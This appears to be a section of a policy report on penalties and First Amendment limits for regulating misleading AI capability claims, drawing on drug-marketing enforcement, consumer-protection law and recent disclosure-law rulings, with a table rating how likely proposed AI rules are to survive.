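Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers. It can do so without going to court first, even for a first offense. A developer with $5 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to $500 million for a claim that would lead to an order from the FTC.

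European Union law forbids misleading statements and omissions. Authorities can require a company to produce evidence for its factual claims. When several national authorities act together on a cross-border case, the maximum fine must be at least 4 percent of the company's turnover in the countries concerned.

Actual fines may be much smaller than these maximums. The rules protect consumers, so a company that misleads a hospital or another business is subject to separate and generally weaker laws.

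### Why drug companies have paid billions

A misleading advertisement does not make an AI product illegal to sell, as it can with a drug. A drug is *misbranded* if its advertising lacks the required true summary of its risks and effectiveness, or if its maker intends it for a use for which the label gives no adequate directions. Shipping a misbranded drug across state lines is a crime even if the company meant no harm, and the government can seize the drug.

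The largest penalties have come from *off-label* promotion, which is promoting a product for uses the FDA has not approved. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion, including $1 billion for criminal charges. It pleaded guilty to misbranding two antidepressants and withholding safety data about a diabetes drug.

Part of the case concerned selective reporting. GlaxoSmithKline had promoted Paxil, an antidepressant, for patients under 18, although the FDA had not approved it for them. The government alleged that the company helped publish a journal article that misreported a failed trial in this age group as a success, and that it withheld from doctors the results of two other trials that had also failed to show a benefit.

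The fines for misleading advertisements are much smaller. FDA can seek up to $250,000 for the first false television advertisement in three years. The billions come largely from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses when someone causes it to pay a false claim. Public health programs had paid for many of the off-label prescriptions. Whistleblowers who start such a case can receive up to 30 percent of what the government recovers, so employees have a strong reason to report what they know.

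The three main drugs in the GlaxoSmithKline case had sales of about $28 billion in the years concerned, so the $3 billion settlement came to about 11 percent of that revenue. By the earlier formula, a company with a high profit margin might still have made money after paying such a settlement.

The False Claims Act already applies to AI. If a developer sells an agency a system with a falsified accuracy figure, and the figure mattered to the decision to pay, the government could seek triple damages. The Act protects only government customers, but it would give an employee who knows that test results were discarded a financial reason to report it.

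### Sanctions that AI rules could borrow

Withdrawing a claim is the mildest sanction and often comes too late, as it did with Google's Gemini video. The company should also have to publish a correction that reaches the same audience. In 1977 a federal appeals court upheld an FTC order requiring the maker of Listerine to state in its advertisements that the mouthwash would not help prevent colds or sore throats, until it had spent $10 million on advertising. For an online video, views are a better measure than dollars. If a million people saw the video, the company should keep promoting the correction until about a million people have seen it.

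In a more recent example from drug law, Bayer agreed in 2009 to spend $20 million on corrective advertising for its birth-control pill Yaz and to submit its advertisements to the FDA for advance review for six years. Advance review would suit an AI company that had repeatedly misled people, because it burdens only the offender.

Requiring executives to certify AI claims would make a named person responsible for them. American chief executives already certify their companies' financial reports, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. For an AI claim, an executive could certify that the company kept a record of every test behind the claim and disclosed any that contradicted it. An executive who has to sign is more likely to ask how many takes the crew filmed for a demonstration. The requirement should cover only major launches and safety claims, because executives who had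 to certify every claim would sign without reading.

Losing government business is the most powerful of these sanctions but the hardest to use. A drug company convicted of certain crimes can lose access to Medicare and Medicaid, which few large companies could survive. When Pfizer settled a $2.3 billion case in 2009, a subsidiary pleaded guilty. Pfizer itself stayed in the programs because patients depended on its medicines. Agencies that rely on two or three AI developers would face the same difficulty. A narrower sanction, such as refusing to buy the product concerned until an outside evaluator has retested it, is more believable.

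### What the First Amendment allows

The Constitution protects advertising, but less than it protects political speech. The main test comes from *Central Hudson* (1980), in which the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on advertisements promoting electricity. Under that test, the government may ban an advertisement that is misleading or concerns something illegal. To restrict any other advertisement, the government must show that it has a substantial interest, that its rule directly advances that interest, and that the rule restricts no more speech than necessary.

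In *Zauderer* (1985), an Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose this. The government may generally compel an advertiser to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. The travel video is a close match because its caption was true but left out a fact, in this case a number.

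Two later cases, both about drug marketing, narrowed what the government can do. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that kept drug companies from using pharmacy records to tailor their sales pitches to individual doctors, but let universities and others use the same records. The Court applied heightened scrutiny because the law singled out particular speakers and a particular message.

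In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), a federal appeals court voted two to one to throw out the conviction of a salesman who had promoted a narcolepsy drug for unapproved uses. The court reasoned that the government had prosecuted him for his speech, and that doctors may lawfully prescribe drugs for such uses. The ruling binds courts in only three states, and it doesn't protect false or misleading promotion.

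*Caronia* suggests that copying the approved label for AI carries a legal risk. If a developer's capability statement covered only hotel bookings and the developer truthfully advertised that its assistant could also book trains, a rule that punished the advertisement merely because trains weren't in the statement would be vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. It would be much safer to require evidence for the train claim.

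### Recent rulings on required disclosures

*Zauderer* now protects disclosure laws less reliably. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) traces the change to a 2018 case in which the Supreme Court emphasized that a required disclosure must be "uncontroversial". Since then, courts have struck down cancer warnings about two chemicals because scientists disagreed about the risk. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has also blocked laws requiring online companies to report on their handling of hate speech and on risks to children. In both cases it applied strict scrutiny, a test that few laws survive.

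The first test case for AI concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's xAI sued. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law for now, reasoning that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare products. But he applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* test, partly because the law was not aimed at misleading advertising. xAI appealed. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit had not published a decision by November 28.

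On November 9, 2026, the same court let California require large companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It found that requiring companies to report emissions from suppliers and customers, or to publish reports on climate-related financial risk, probably violated the First Amendment (Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026)). The first reports under the requirement it allowed were due the next day (WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026)).

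The ruling is preliminary, but its reasoning may also apply to rules that require AI companies to assess risk. "Our model solved 12 of 50 hacking tasks" resembles a company's report on its own emissions, while "Our model poses a low risk of catastrophe" requires a forecast and a judgment, as the report on financial risk does. Keeping such assessments confidential might not avoid the free-speech problem, because the reports on risks to children raised it even though they went only to the state attorney general, on request.

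### The FTC's draft on AI accuracy

In July 2026 the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on its draft statement, which would treat secret ideological steering of AI answers as deception. The comment period closed on July 31. A developer could avoid liability by clearly disclosing its ideological objectives. The FTC also argues in the draft that federal law overrides state laws that would force developers to deceive customers, and it names Colorado's AI law in the announcement.

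The draft is partly sound, because a company that advertises a neutral assistant and secretly instructs it to favor one political party is advertising falsely. But the draft also treats quite general marketing as a promise of accuracy. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the FTC identified no false advertisement or deceived consumer. BCLP's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE?* (2026), a law firm's review, finds that all but one of the draft's examples are hypothetical, and that the real one is a conventional case about a tool that supposedly replaced human workers.

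Critics from different political camps oppose federal policing of what AI systems say. The R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), from a free-market research group, opposes such policing but supports action against conflicting state laws. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three advocacy groups, argue that developers' choices about answers are protected editing, much like a newspaper's. They add that no general-purpose model can be accurate as a whole, although a particular statement can be. Their comment also notes that the FTC cites no survey of what consumers expect, and that its footnotes quote developers making different promises.

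The critics are right about the remedy. A company that exaggerates its product's accuracy can simply stop, but under the draft it might have to redesign the product or publish a statement about its own ideology, which is hardly an uncontroversial fact. The critics accept that the FTC may police claims about what a product can do, so this dispute doesn't put cases like Workado's at risk. The draft had apparently not been finalized as of early December 2026. Even a final version would not bind courts, which would decide for themselves what Section 5 means.

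### Which AI rules would probably survive

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025) distinguishes between disclosures about regulated conduct, factual commercial disclosures and "speech about speech". Courts are most lenient with the first kind and strictest with the last. The table applies these categories and the cases above to the rules proposed for AI. The ratings are estimates, and the appeal over AB 2013 could change several of them.

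| Government rule | Chance of surviving | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading advertisements, and evidence for every factual claim | Very good | Misleading advertising has no protection under *Central Hudson* |
| A video of a success must show the number of attempts | Good | The number is a fact that corrects a false impression, as in *Zauderer* |
| A short capability statement with the version, test conditions and results | Fair to good | Factual and tied to a product, but perhaps subject to the stricter *Central Hudson* test |
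| Registering the tests behind an advertisement and publishing all their results | Fair | Closely tied to the claim, though the burden is heavier |
| Publishing results on a core set of benchmarks, whatever the company advertises | Doubtful | Experts dispute what many benchmarks measure |
| Publishing the developer's own assessment of catastrophic risk | Doubtful | Requires opinion and prediction, like the climate-risk reports |
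| Government approval before any claim appears | Poor | Delays truthful speech along with false speech |
| The same rules for research papers | Poor | Courts give scientific debate much more protection |
| The same rules for testimony and policy essays | Very poor | Political speech has the strongest protection |

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation think that a mandatory set of benchmarks would raise First Amendment concerns today because the tests have too many flaws. But they think a developer could use benchmark results as evidence for claims it has already chosen to make. This favors the claim-by-claim approach over a general duty to publish scores. The groups also think that a well-drafted requirement to publish model cards could survive a First Amendment challenge.

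Whether courts uphold laws such as California's SB 53 may depend on which part a company challenges. A ban on materially false statements is easier to defend than a requirement to publish a risk assessment. No appeals court has ruled on either part yet.

Research papers are harder to separate from advertising than the table suggests, because companies use them to sell products. A 2013 case involved two makers of a drug that helps premature babies breathe. One funded a study that favored its own product, and the other sued, complaining among other things that the article left out relevant data. A federal appeals court dismissed the case, reasoning that scientists should settle such disagreements, at least when nobody has fabricated the data. Selective reporting in a paper may therefore go unpunished. But if a company prints "Proven twice as effective" on a brochure and cites a paper, the brochure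 is an advertisement, and the company needs evidence for the claim.

The boundary between commercial speech and policy speech is also unclear. In 2002 California's highest court ruled that Nike's public replies to criticism of its factories could count as commercial speech, partly because Nike was trying to keep its customers. The US Supreme Court took up the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the question, and Nike then settled. An AI executive who tells a newspaper that a model "can't help anyone build a weapon" is both speaking on a public issue and reassuring customers. A rule against such statements would be safest if it covered only knowing falsehoods about specific test results and exempted mistaken predictions.

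These limits do not apply to private organizations. Leaderboard operators can require developers to publish every score, journals can refuse to publish unregistered tests, and hospitals can demand a risk assessment before buying a system. The government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator, so it could ask for the same documents in its contracts. The rules least likely to survive as law could therefore work as conditions of sale or publication.
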